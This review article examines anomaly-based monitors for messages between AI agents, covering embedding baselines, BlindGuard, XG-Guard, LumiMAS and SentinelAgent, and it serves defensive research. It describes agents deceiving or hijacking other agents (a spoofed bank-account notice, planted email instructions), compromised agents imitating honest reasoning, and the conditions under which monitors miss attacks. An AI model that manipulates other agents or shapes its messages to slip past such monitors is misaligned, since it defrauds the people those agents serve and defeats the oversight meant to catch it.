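# Limits of anomaly-based monitoring for messages between AI agents

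## What agents send each other and how an anomaly monitor reads it

Anomaly-based monitoring looks for problems without needing a list of known ones. Software learns a statistical description of normal events, called the baseline, and raises an alarm when a new event differs too much from it. Banks have long monitored card payments this way, and network administrators use it to monitor traffic. Researchers now propose it for messages between AI agents, which are programs that use language models to plan and act with little supervision. Several agents that do a task by exchanging messages form a multi-agent system. The researchers hope that when one agent manipulates another, the message will stand out from ordinary ones.

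### Content, metadata and who can see them

One common format for such messages is Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that Google published in April 2025. More than 150 organizations support it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), and companies already use it in supply chains, finance and insurance. An A2A message consists of parts, each containing text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). Google Cloud's *Message* reference also lists fields for message, conversation and task identifiers, a role, and optional extras.

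In an early version (0.2.1) of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, messages don't include the sender's identity or a timestamp, both of which would help a monitor. The sender is identified by the credentials of the web connection, and the timestamp is part of the task's status. The record of who sent what to whom, and when, therefore has to come largely from the logs of the systems at either end.

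A message's metadata is the record of its sender, recipient, time, length and tool used, while its content is what the message's parts hold. (A2A also has a much narrower field named "metadata", which holds whatever the sender chooses to attach.) *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system for multi-agent applications that separates the two, with one detector trained on the text that the agents produce and another on running time, token counts and the number of tool calls.

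A company that runs all the agents in a system can log everything. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents such a system as a graph in which every message or tool call is a timestamped line between two nodes. Each line records the text, the tool arguments, the response and the agent's written reasoning, and the monitor has privileged access to all of it.

Much less is visible when the agents belong to different companies. A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. According to Ghumare, a client cannot see that agent's tools, memory, model or plan, only its public description, a task number and the states the task passes through. A buyer sees what a supplier's agent writes to it, but not what the agent has just read or what it is telling other customers, so any baseline for that supplier has to come from one end of one channel. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce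 between agents, points out that one adversary can create many identities, and a new identity has no history to compare with. Version 1.0 of A2A adds signed descriptions that let a client verify cryptographically whose agent it is dealing with, but a valid signature is not evidence that the agent's statements are true.

### Manipulation, error and compromise

Manipulation here means sending a message intended to make the receiving agent act against the interests of those it serves, through false statements, hidden instructions or pressure. There is no agreed definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) covers AI systems that influence people, and finds that definitions differ along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it causes harm. The definition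 used here is based on intent and harm but not covertness, because an open threat can also make an agent act against its owner's interests.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo et al., 2026) sorts deliberate influence between agents by how it works on the target. Persuasion offers arguments or framings that the target takes into its own reasoning, deception gives it false premises, and coercion uses threats and penalties. Deception and coercion count as manipulation when the aim is to harm the people the target works for, but an honest argument does not, even if it changes the outcome. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), for example, businesses try to win over buying agents with made-up certifications, false claims of popularity, appeals to fear of competitors, and text that imitates system instructions.

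The word "meant" needs a definition when applied to software. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective, which excludes accidental influence. An agent that misreads a table and passes on a wrong price has made an honest error, though the false statement may cause a loss. Deliberate attacks and honest errors are easy to confuse in practice. When Solomon and colleagues had a language model sort the failures their detectors had found, it tended to label deliberate attacks as hallucinations, the ordinary false outputs of language models.

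Whether an agent is compromised is a separate question from whether its messages are manipulative. Agents are usually compromised by hijacking, which *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines as planting malicious instructions in data that an agent will take in. A hijacked agent may manipulate other agents, or it may delete files and send no messages. Manipulation can also occur without a compromised agent. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) showed that an adversary can subvert a whole system by altering messages in transit, without compromising any of its agents. An uncompromised model may also pursue aims its owner never gave it, a risk that CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*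 (2026) lists separately from adversarial data and planted backdoors. The risk list from OWASP (2025), a software security foundation, also separates spoofed messages between agents from rogue agents.

### A company with a million messages a day

Suppose a company's agents exchange one million messages a day, among themselves and with the agents of suppliers and customers, and twenty of those messages are manipulative. In one of the twenty, a supplier's agent writes that the supplier's bank account has changed and gives the number to use for the next invoice. The message is worded like any other notice of this kind, but the account belongs to a thief.

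The message arrives in ordinary circumstances. The company has dealt with the sender for years, and the notice comes during working hours and is about the usual length. The same sentence would be true if the supplier had changed banks, or an honest error if the agent had copied an outdated number from a file.

### A simple monitor for content

*When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a general design that monitors for message content often follow. The monitor turns each message into a vector, adjusts the vector for what neighboring agents have written, computes an anomaly score from it, and flags, drops or discounts messages with suspicious scores. The simplest version skips the adjustment and has four steps.

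It begins with a text encoder, a neural network that maps any text to a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar lists. A popular small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces 384 numbers per text. The company runs the encoder on a collection of clean messages, meaning messages it has good reason to think are harmless.

Next it averages the clean vectors. With $N$ clean messages and embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_N$, the average, or centroid, is

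$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i .$$

The anomaly score of a new message $x$ is its cosine distance from that centroid:

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos(e_x, c).$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a higher score means a less typical message. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses these two formulas to check the answers of a single model. For example, in two dimensions, if the clean messages have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the centroid is (0.9, 0.3) and each clean message scores about 0.05. A new message at (0.6, 0.8) scores about 0.18.

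The last step is to set a threshold. The company scores 10,000 clean messages that were not used in the average and finds the score that only 100 of them exceed, which is the 99th percentile of clean scores. Any later message that scores above it raises an alarm.

One percent of harmless messages will now raise an alarm, because the company chose the threshold to have that effect. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the exact version. Compare the new score $S$ with $n$ clean scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$ and compute

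$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S\}}{n + 1}.$$

If the alarm goes off only when $p \le 0.01$, the chance that a harmless message triggers it is at most 1%. With 999 clean scores, for instance, a new message raises an alarm when no more than nine of them are at least as high as its own. The guarantee holds for any encoder and any distance. It requires future harmless messages to be exchangeable with the clean sample, which roughly means that both come from the same source and that their order carries no information. It no longer holds when normal traffic changes. The company with a million messages a day would get about 10,000 false alarms a day.

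The four steps don't determine how many of the twenty manipulative messages the monitor will catch, because none of the steps used a manipulative message. If all twenty use strange language and score above the threshold, the monitor catches every one. But they may read like routine business, with scores spread out just as clean scores are. Each then has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, and the company catches one every five days on average. The threshold and the number of false alarms are the same in both cases. Even a monitor that gave every message a random score would keep its false-alarm rate at 1%. Hennhöfer and colleagues state explicitly that the guarantee does not cover how well the score separates normal from abnormal, although this decides how many real anomalies the monitor finds.

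That separation depends on the encoder, and there is some reason to doubt that the encoder is reliable. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a safety check that compares a rewritten instruction with its original and raises an alarm when their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check caught none of 56 edits that broke the meaning. When an instruction to withhold a study drug from certain patients was changed into one to administer it, the similarity was still 0.9608. Edits that altered a quantity or unit mostly scored closer to the original than faithful rewrites did, because they changed far fewer words. The test sets were small, and the audit covered a single product, which compares pairs of texts, whereas the centroid monitor compares a text with an average. The two best of nine encoder setups also distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well once Frias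 held the amount of shared wording equal. Still, a false bank notice differs from a true one by only a few digits, which seems unlikely to move its vector far.

### The same monitor for metadata

The method does not require text. Suppose the company counts each sender's messages per hour. For one sender, it has 1,000 clean hours on record, ten of which had more than 140 messages. With the threshold at 140, about 1% of normal hours will raise an alarm. If the sender is an agent that works around the clock, that means one false alarm roughly every four days.

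The unit matters because flagging 1% of messages creates a very different workload from flagging 1% of hours. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) gives a similar conversion for sensor readings. At one reading every ten seconds, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% still means a false alarm about every three hours. The paper also includes the same caveat, that such a threshold does not prove that attacks can be separated from normal readings.

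The bank notice adds only one message to the supplier's hourly count, so this monitor is very unlikely to detect it. Metadata are better suited to detecting manipulation that changes when or how often agents act. Solomon and colleagues tested both of their detectors on agents that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. In one attack, a web page lured agents into repeatedly following deceptive links. The metadata detector flagged 97% of the attacked runs and 9% of the normal ones. In another attack, the attackers put false information into a database that the agents consulted. The same kind of detector flagged 80% of the attacked runs but also 75% of the normal ones, so it barely distinguished them. The content detector did better on the poisoned database, flagging 71% of the attacked runs and 28% of the normal ones.

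### The measures

Each of those pairs of percentages is a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. A worked example of these and related measures uses 1,000 messages, 100 of them manipulative, and a monitor that raises an alarm on 80 of the manipulative messages and 45 of the 900 harmless ones.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all items that are manipulative | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
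| Detection rate | share of manipulative items that raise an alarm | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| False-alarm rate | share of harmless items that raise an alarm | 45 / 900 = 5% |
| Precision | share of alarms that are right | 80 / 125 = 64% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and detection rate | (2 × 0.64 × 0.80) / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71 |

People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false. In the example, the false-alarm rate is 5%, but 36% of the alarms are false. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is 50% in Solomon and colleagues' test sets and 0.002% in the company with a million messages.

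F1 inherits that dependence, which matters when builders use it to choose thresholds. Both *LumiMAS* and *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* pick the threshold with the best F1. This method requires labeled examples of the attack, fits the threshold to the attacks in the sample, and does not control the false-alarm rate. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that sets its threshold using only compliant examples, at the 90th percentile of their scores. About a tenth of those examples therefore score above the threshold, which is acceptable in this system because a message above it only goes into a buffer that a language model later reads from.

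AUC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen manipulative item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two manipulative messages score 0.30 and 0.10, and three harmless ones score 0.05, 0.08 and 0.20, there are six pairs of one manipulative and one harmless message. The manipulative message scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

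The choice of distance measure alone can change the AUC substantially. *Trust The Typical* (2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones and got an AUC of 0.733 with straight-line distance. On the same texts, it got 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the safe texts vary in each direction. But AUC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones no company could accept, so a monitor with a high AUC can still miss most attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

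### Other ways to check a message

A learned baseline has three main alternatives. Signature-based detection matches messages against descriptions of known attacks, such as a stock phrase telling an agent to forget its previous rules. Specification-based detection flags anything that breaks a written rule, such as a ban on changing a supplier's payment details until someone has telephoned the supplier. A model judge is a language model that classifies a message, or the record of a whole run, as harmful or not. A single system can use several of these methods. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a design that puts fast filters in front of a slower model judge and adds behavioral baselines to detect patterns visible only across many messages, such as sudden bursts of activity.

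## The case for learning a baseline of normal messages

The main argument for a learned baseline is that it is not limited to attacks and violations that somebody thought of beforehand, as signatures and written rules are. Dorothy Denning made this argument for computer systems in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Denning hypothesized that exploiting a system's weaknesses requires using the system abnormally, so security violations will show up as unusual patterns in its records. For example, someone guessing passwords causes many failed logins, and a thief with a stolen account may log in at odd hours. Denning proposed keeping a statistical profile of each user's normal activity and reporting departures from it.

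If the hypothesis is right, builders can learn from normal activity alone, without labeled examples of attacks. They may also catch new attacks, as long as those attacks look abnormal. Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues (1988) put the idea into practice in a system called IDES, which learned the behavior patterns of users and remote computers and reported deviations. IDES did not rely only on learned patterns, because it also had a component for written knowledge about known vulnerabilities and intrusion scenarios.

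Both advantages matter for AI agents. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *BlindGuard* that real attacks on multi-agent systems are rare and often disguised, so it is hard to collect enough labeled examples to train a detector. They add that a detector trained on one kind of attack may miss others, and that attackers keep changing their methods. They therefore built a monitor, also called BlindGuard, that learns only from conversations without attacks.

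### How BlindGuard works

BlindGuard is designed for groups of agents that work on the same question over several rounds. In each round, every agent reads the responses of the agents linked to it and then writes its own. If an attacker compromises some agents, their wrong answers can spread through the group. BlindGuard tries to identify the compromised agents after each round and cut them off before the next.

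Like the simple monitor for content, it starts with embeddings. The response of agent $i$ has the embedding $x_i$, which comes from an encoder called Sentence-BERT. BlindGuard then puts three vectors side by side: the agent's own, a weighted average of its neighbors' vectors, and the average over all $N$ agents. A small neural network $g_\theta$ compresses them into one representation of the agent:

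$$z_i = g_\theta\Big(x_i \;\Big\Vert\; \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \hat{A}_{ij}\, x_j \;\Big\Vert\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} x_k\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of neighbors, $\hat{A}_{ij}$ is the weight of each link, and the double bars mean the vectors are joined end to end. The average over the whole group is included for cases where several compromised agents are linked to each other, because each agrees with its neighbors but the cluster may still differ from everyone else.

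The network $g_\theta$ needs something abnormal to learn from, and Miao and colleagues have no attacks to give it. They make artificial ones by picking random agents in normal conversations and adding noise to their vectors:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \alpha \lVert x_i \rVert \frac{\epsilon_i}{\lVert \epsilon_i \rVert}$$

The vector $\epsilon_i$ points in a random direction, and $\alpha$ sets how far the embedding moves relative to its own length. Miao and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.8$. With hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the original vector, so the corrupted vector has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.8^2} = 0.78$ with the original. In one set of tests, AUC was between 0.73 and 0.75 for $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.8, but it fell to 0.52 with too little noise ($\alpha = 0.03$) and to 0.63 with too much ($\alpha = 10$).

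Training then pulls the representations of normal agents together and pushes the corrupted ones away from them. For two agents $i$ and $j$ with the same label, normal or corrupted, the quantity to minimize is essentially

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ij}/\tau} + \sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between $z_i$ and $z_j$, $k$ runs over the agents with the other label, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how much small differences count. The expression is near zero when $i$ is much more similar to $j$ than to any agent with the other label.

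When BlindGuard is in use, an agent's anomaly score is its average similarity to all agents in the conversation, with the sign reversed:

$$s(v_i) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \cos(z_i, z_j)$$

Suppose four honest agents have a cosine of 0.9 with one another, and a fifth, compromised agent has a cosine of 0.3 with each of them. Every agent has a cosine of 1 with itself. The honest agents then each score −(1 + 2.7 + 0.3)/5 = −0.80, and the compromised one scores −(1 + 1.2)/5 = −0.44, the highest in the group. BlindGuard removes the links of the highest-scoring agents, so in the next round the remaining agents read only one another's messages.

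BlindGuard's baseline therefore comes from both past traffic, which shapes the network $g_\theta$, and the current conversation, in which the score compares each agent with the others. This comparison works only if most of the agents are honest and there are more than two of them. With two agents, the formula gives both the same score, −(1 + cos(z₁, z₂))/2, whatever they write. The false bank notice from the supplier's agent passes between two agents, so BlindGuard's score could not show which of them was the problem.

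### What BlindGuard's tests found

Miao and colleagues compromised exactly three agents in each test. They connected the agents in a chain, in a tree, in a star with one agent in the center, or at random. They used three types of attack. Prompt attacks changed the compromised agents' instructions, tool attacks abused the external tools that agents call, and memory attacks planted false records in the agents' memory. The questions came mostly from standard tests of common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4o mini.

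Across all these combinations, BlindGuard's AUC ranged from about 0.60, for prompt attacks on mathematics questions in a tree, to 0.94, for tool attacks in a star. Three general-purpose anomaly detectors usually did worse, and on some attacks they did no better than guessing. Removing links also made attacks less likely to succeed. With prompt attacks on common-sense questions in a star network, the attack success rate after three rounds fell from 50% without a defense to 22%. In larger groups attacked through memory, the rate fell from 30% to 6% with 20 agents and from 21% to 4% with 50.

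The best evidence for learning from normal traffic alone is a comparison of BlindGuard with G-Safeguard, a detector that Shilong Wang and colleagues published in 2025. Both represent the agents as a network, but G-Safeguard learns from labeled examples of compromised agents. On the kinds of attack it had been trained on, its AUC was between 0.94 and 1.00, well above BlindGuard's. Miao and colleagues then trained G-Safeguard on prompt attacks and tested it on memory attacks.

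| AUC on memory attacks | G-Safeguard, familiar attack | G-Safeguard, unfamiliar attack | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Tree | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Star | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Denning's hypothesis would predict this result. G-Safeguard lost most of its advantage over guessing when the attack changed. BlindGuard had never trained on an attack, so the change could not make its training outdated. But the result covers only one change of attack and one set of questions. An AUC of 0.76 is also modest, since it means that an honest agent scores higher than a compromised one about one time in four.

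Miao and colleagues also gave BlindGuard information that a company would not have, by setting it to flag the three highest-scoring agents when they had compromised exactly three. They fixed the number because some of the rival detectors would otherwise have flagged nearly every agent. They also tested a version that flags any agent scoring above a fixed threshold. Against memory attacks, this version did about as well as the original in the chain and the tree, but the attack success rate rose from 9% to 16% in the star and from 9% to 15% in the random network.

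Flagging agents in a group that isn't under attack could ruin the group's work, but BlindGuard did little harm in these tests. The groups answered 88% to 90% of one set of questions correctly with BlindGuard and 90% without it, and they answered all of a second set correctly either way. This accuracy is weak evidence of how rarely BlindGuard flags honest agents, because a group can lose a few members and still find the right answer. The monitor added about two seconds to three rounds that took around half a minute.

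It is less clear how much of BlindGuard's performance comes from learning. Miao and colleagues removed the trained network and applied the same score directly to the Sentence-BERT vectors. Compared with this version, training raised AUC against prompt attacks on common-sense questions by 0.07 to 0.20 in three of the agent networks and lowered it by 0.03 in the random one. Against memory attacks, training added only 0.01 to 0.05. Most of BlindGuard's success against memory attacks therefore comes from comparing agents that are answering the same question, which requires no training on past traffic.

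Miao and colleagues also tested compromised agents that imitated the reasoning of honest ones, and AUC stayed between 0.76 and 0.84. But individual cases showed the same weakness. On a question about the chance that a student would have to hand in homework, BlindGuard missed malicious agents that stayed on topic and added plausible remarks, such as that substitute teachers often still collect homework. It also flagged honest agents that made an extra assumption or set out their calculation in an unusual format. Miao and colleagues conclude that BlindGuard is strongest when a response differs in meaning from the rest of the conversation, and weaker when attacks are subtle and on-topic or when honest agents reason in different styles.

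### A baseline for each conversation

What counts as normal depends on what the agents are discussing. A notice about bank details is ordinary in a conversation about invoices but odd in one about delivery routes, and a single average over all of a company's messages can't reflect that difference. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe XG-Guard, a monitor that gives each conversation its own baseline. Several of them also worked on BlindGuard.

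XG-Guard averages the representations of all the agents in a conversation to represent the conversation's theme. An agent's anomaly score depends on its distance from that theme. To train the monitor without examples of attacks, Pan and colleagues take normal conversations and compare each agent with the theme of its own conversation and the theme of another picked at random. The monitor learns to match the agent to the first theme and not the second. Training therefore uses a message on the wrong subject as a substitute for an attack, while BlindGuard uses a vector moved in a random direction. Neither substitute closely resembles an attack such as a false bank notice sent during a conversation about invoices.

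XG-Guard also scores individual tokens, the words and parts of words that language models process. Pan and colleagues reason that a harmful instruction may take up only a few words of a long and otherwise harmless response, so that a single vector for the whole response hides it. They combine the two scores as

$$s = \hat{s}^{\text{sentence}} + \mathrm{Cov}(\hat{s}^{\text{sentence}}, \hat{s}^{\text{token}}) \cdot \hat{s}^{\text{token}},$$

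where the hats mean that each score has been put on a common scale. The covariance is positive when the two scores tend to rise and fall together across agents, and then the token score adds to the total. When the scores rank the agents in opposite orders, the covariance is negative and reverses the sign of the token score. This matters because a few striking words from compromised agents can pull the theme itself toward the attack. With a simple average in place of this formula, AUC on tool attacks in a tree fell from 0.996 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Without the token scores at all, it was 0.91.

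The test design was the same as BlindGuard's, including the instruction to flag the top three agents. XG-Guard's AUC ranged from 0.87 to 0.996, and BlindGuard's ranged from 0.56 to 0.94 in the same tests. Two of XG-Guard's values were slightly below 0.90, both for prompt attacks on common-sense questions, although Pan and colleagues write that it exceeded 0.90 in every setting. XG-Guard's advantage over BlindGuard was largest for prompt attacks on mathematics questions, where its AUC was at least 0.97 and BlindGuard's was 0.56 to 0.74.

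The token scores also show a person reviewing an alarm where to start. In Pan and colleagues' examples, XG-Guard highlighted phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details". It sometimes highlighted punctuation marks too, because the encoder mixes information from nearby words into them. The theme is still an average over the agents in the conversation, including any compromised ones, so XG-Guard, like BlindGuard, needs most of the agents to be honest.

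### Metadata and interaction graphs

A monitor that compares a run with earlier runs of the same system doesn't need an honest majority, at least if the earlier runs were clean. LumiMAS, the system described above with separate detectors for text and metadata, works this way. Solomon and colleagues recorded more than 2,000 harmless runs of each application and trained autoencoders on them. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Because it is trained only on normal runs, it should reconstruct those well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the anomaly score. A third autoencoder checks the compressed text and metadata for unusual combinations.

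Here are the results for this combined detector, with agents running on GPT-4o mini:

| Problem in the run | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 65% | 12% |
| Bias | 65% | 33% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's prompt | 84% | 24% |
| Malicious web page | 94% | 6% |
| Poisoned database | 61% | 65% |

The first two rows describe failures of the model rather than attacks. Solomon and colleagues tested seven scenarios, three of them with malicious prompts. Across all seven, the combined detector averaged a 77% detection rate, a 27% false-alarm rate and an F1 of 0.75. They recommend it as the most stable of the three detectors, but the text detector alone averaged slightly better, with 79% detection and 25% false alarms. Much of the difference comes from the poisoned database scenario, where adding metadata to the text made the result worse than guessing.

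LumiMAS's practical advantages are clearer. Its combined detector took an average of 0.06 seconds to check a run, compared with more than eight seconds for the fastest detector based on a language model, and it used no paid tokens. Training took under five minutes on a graphics processor, so a company could retrain often. But LumiMAS needs labeled failures to set its alarm threshold, so it doesn't fully achieve detection without labeled attacks.

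SentinelAgent, also often described as anomaly detection, learns much less from traffic. He and colleagues begin with a graph of all the paths that messages and tool calls are allowed to take. A language model reads the system's configuration and drafts a list of normal and abnormal behaviors for each agent, which security experts revise. While the agents work, SentinelAgent builds a second graph of what they do. It compares the paths in that graph with a library of known attack paths and uses other language models to check the agents and messages along the way. He and colleagues considered treating every path outside the expected ones as a possible attack, but decided this would cause too many false alarms.

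The SentinelAgent paper reports that the tool detected the attacks in both test systems, but it gives no detection or false-alarm rates. One system was an email assistant in which one agent sorted incoming mail, a second summarized it and a third wrote replies. In one attack, instructions in an email caused the assistant to forward a message containing a malicious link. The message went from inbox to sorter to reply-writer to outgoing mail, the same route as harmless automatic replies, so the shape of the interaction graph alone could not reveal the attack. SentinelAgent also had to examine the instructions in the email and the address that the reply went to. The example supports recording interactions as a graph, since that shows where a problem began, but it is weak evidence for learned baselines.

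### Guidance from industry

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends baselines in its security guidance for customers who build agents. In *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies*, AWS advises customers to measure how often agents message each other, how often each workflow runs, how quickly agents respond, how many errors occur between each pair of agents, and which agents communicate. Customers should collect these measurements during normal operation and have software raise an alarm when later ones deviate. AWS warns that turning on anomaly detection without first establishing a baseline leads to too many false alarms or to missed problems.

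The companion page, AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, calls for a separate baseline for each agent. A coding agent and an agent that looks up documents normally behave so differently that a common threshold would suit neither. For a customer-support agent, the page suggests tracking the number of outgoing emails and how often the agent retrieves records across customers. For a coding agent, it suggests tracking the number of code changes and the commands the agent runs. When a deviation is severe enough, software should save a copy of the agent's memory and current work for investigators, revoke the agent's credentials, and notify any workflows that depend on it. AWS wants this to happen within minutes, because a compromised agent could otherwise keep working for hours before a person acts. Restoring the agent should require approval from more than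 one person.

Both pages mainly cover metadata and the quality of agents' work, so their measurements would have the same trouble with a single bank notice as the hourly message count. AWS reports no detection or false-alarm rates for these measurements. The guidance shows that a large provider considers baselines practical, but it isn't independent evidence that baselines catch manipulation, because AWS sells the monitoring products it recommends.

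OWASP's risk list puts spoofed messages under insecure communication between agents and cites a case in which they misdirected whole clusters of agents. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* attributes this risk to weak authentication and weak checks on whether messages have been altered. Signing messages addresses those causes directly. A baseline might still reveal the effects of a spoofed message, such as two agents communicating for the first time, and it remains useful if an attacker takes over an agent with valid credentials.

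### Are agents more regular than human users?

Denning's profiles described people, who change jobs, go on vacation and try new things. Proponents argue that agents should be easier to profile. An agent that only checks invoices receives the same kinds of input every day, calls the same few tools and reports to the same agents. If normal behavior varies less, a company can set a tighter alarm threshold and catch smaller deviations without more false alarms.

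Older evidence shows that software can be regular enough for this. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji recorded the system calls, or requests to the operating system, made by Unix programs that run with special privileges. They found that short sequences of these calls were a good way to distinguish normal from abnormal operation in several common programs. They collected normal behavior both by exercising the programs in as many ways as possible and by tracing them in a live environment. However, a conventional program has a limited number of paths through its code, while a language model can word the same request in a great many ways. The finding therefore applies better to the order in which agents call tools and contact each other than to what they write.

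He and colleagues make a similar argument about how agents are organized. When agents always act in a fixed order, a deviation is easy to notice and to trace to a particular agent. When a central agent decides which others to call, the path varies from run to run, and the monitor has to judge whether the plan makes sense. He and colleagues reason this from the designs and do not measure it. Their reasoning suggests that the argument from regularity holds for fixed pipelines and weakens as companies give agents more freedom to plan.

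Tests of agents give mixed results. LumiMAS had a false-alarm rate of only 6% in the application attacked through a web page, as one would expect if harmless runs were much alike, but 65% in the application with the poisoned database. The threshold also affects both figures. Miao and colleagues found that honest agents answering the same question could differ enough in style to trigger BlindGuard. None of these studies compared agents with human users doing the same work, a comparison needed to test the argument.

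Agents may also behave regularly for a while and then change suddenly. Pan and colleagues note that companies offering language models over the internet may update them without notice, which could make both the agents and the monitor less stable. On its security blog, AWS calls for "living baselines that adapt as agents evolve" because, it argues, static rules designed for human activity can't keep up with agents. This argument supports learning a baseline rather than writing rules by hand, but it assumes that agents' behavior keeps changing, which makes it hard to also assume that agents are more predictable than people.

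## The case against, from decades of intrusion detection

Researchers have been trying Denning's idea on computer networks for almost forty years, but for most of that time network defenders have preferred other tools. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson wrote in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that academic work on anomaly detectors was plentiful, yet operators rarely used machine learning in real networks. Almost every intrusion detection system in daily use matched traffic against signatures of known attacks. Machine learning was doing well at translation, product recommendations and spam filtering, but Sommer and Paxson argued that finding attacks is a fundamentally different task and harder to learn.

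### Why spam filters had it easier

Machine learning is good at recognizing when something new resembles earlier examples. An online shop can recommend a tent to someone who bought a sleeping bag because many other customers bought both. An anomaly detector instead has to recognize when something resembles none of its examples. Sommer and Paxson therefore thought machine learning was better suited to finding variants of known attacks than to finding new attacks, although new attacks are the main reason to want an anomaly detector.

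Spam filters also had examples of both classes. A filter trained on thousands of spam messages and thousands of legitimate ones only needs to find features that separate the two groups, without describing either completely. An anomaly detector usually has examples of almost nothing but normal traffic, so it can't learn which differences matter. It needs a "perfect model of normal", in the words of Stanford lecture notes on the paper.

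The paper's title refers to the closed-world assumption, the rule that anything not on record is false. The rule works for a train timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run. An anomaly detector applies the same rule when it treats everything outside its model of normal traffic as an attack. But no record of past traffic contains every harmless event that will happen later, so new harmless events cause false alarms. Loosening the model reduces these false alarms but also lets some attacks through.

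Designers of agent monitors have already run into this problem, so SentinelAgent doesn't treat every unexpected path as an attack. The comparison of G-Safeguard with BlindGuard only partly fits Sommer and Paxson's view. G-Safeguard, which learned from both normal and attack examples as a spam filter does, did better on familiar attacks but did worse than BlindGuard's baseline on an unfamiliar one. Even on that attack, BlindGuard's model of normal behavior was far from perfect.

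### Expensive mistakes

Mistakes cost more in intrusion detection than in the fields where machine learning had succeeded. The Stanford notes compare three applications:

| Application | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Product recommendations | Low: perhaps a lost sale | Low: the customer keeps shopping |
| Spam filtering | Low: some spam in the inbox | High: a lost important email |
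| Intrusion detection | High: possibly severe damage | High: wasted analyst time |

Missed attacks and false alarms are both serious errors in intrusion detection, whereas the builder of a spam filter can accept more missed spam to lose fewer real emails. An analyst may also need a long time to establish whether an intrusion took place, while people can correct a bad translation as they read it. Attacks are usually a tiny share of traffic, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, as Stefan Axelsson calculated in 1999.

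Gates and Taylor (2006) wrote in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* that researchers had been slow to take this seriously. They questioned nine assumptions behind published network anomaly detectors, including the assumption that false-alarm rates above 1% are acceptable. They quoted a paper that described a false-alarm rate of "only 4.6%", and discussed another detector whose best setting caught 99.9% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 14%. They could not tell whether that was 14% of packets, sessions or something else. They pointed out that even 1% can mean thousands of alarms a day on a busy network.

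### Unusual does not mean harmful

An anomaly alarm means that an event differs from the baseline, but the analyst needs to know whether the event is an attack and what to do about it. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. Ten thousand failed logins on one account may come from someone guessing passwords, or from a user who changed a password and forgot to update an automatic script. If the alarm is that a computer's web traffic "did not match profile", the analyst still has to work out what happened and how to respond. Spam filters rarely have this problem, because knowing that a message is spam is enough reason to remove it.

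Whether an alert is a false alarm also depends on local policy. Gates and Taylor give the example of file-sharing traffic, which a military site may forbid and a university may consider normal. The same detector, watching the same traffic, would then have different false-alarm rates at the two sites.

They also collected cases in which anomalies had harmless causes. In a 1990 study of a computer science department's network, the causes were a storm of broadcast messages, a machine that wouldn't stop transmitting, a new protocol and a graduate student's project. A 2005 study sorted network anomalies into eight classes, only four of which were potentially malicious. The other four included outages, very large data transfers and sudden crowds of legitimate visitors.

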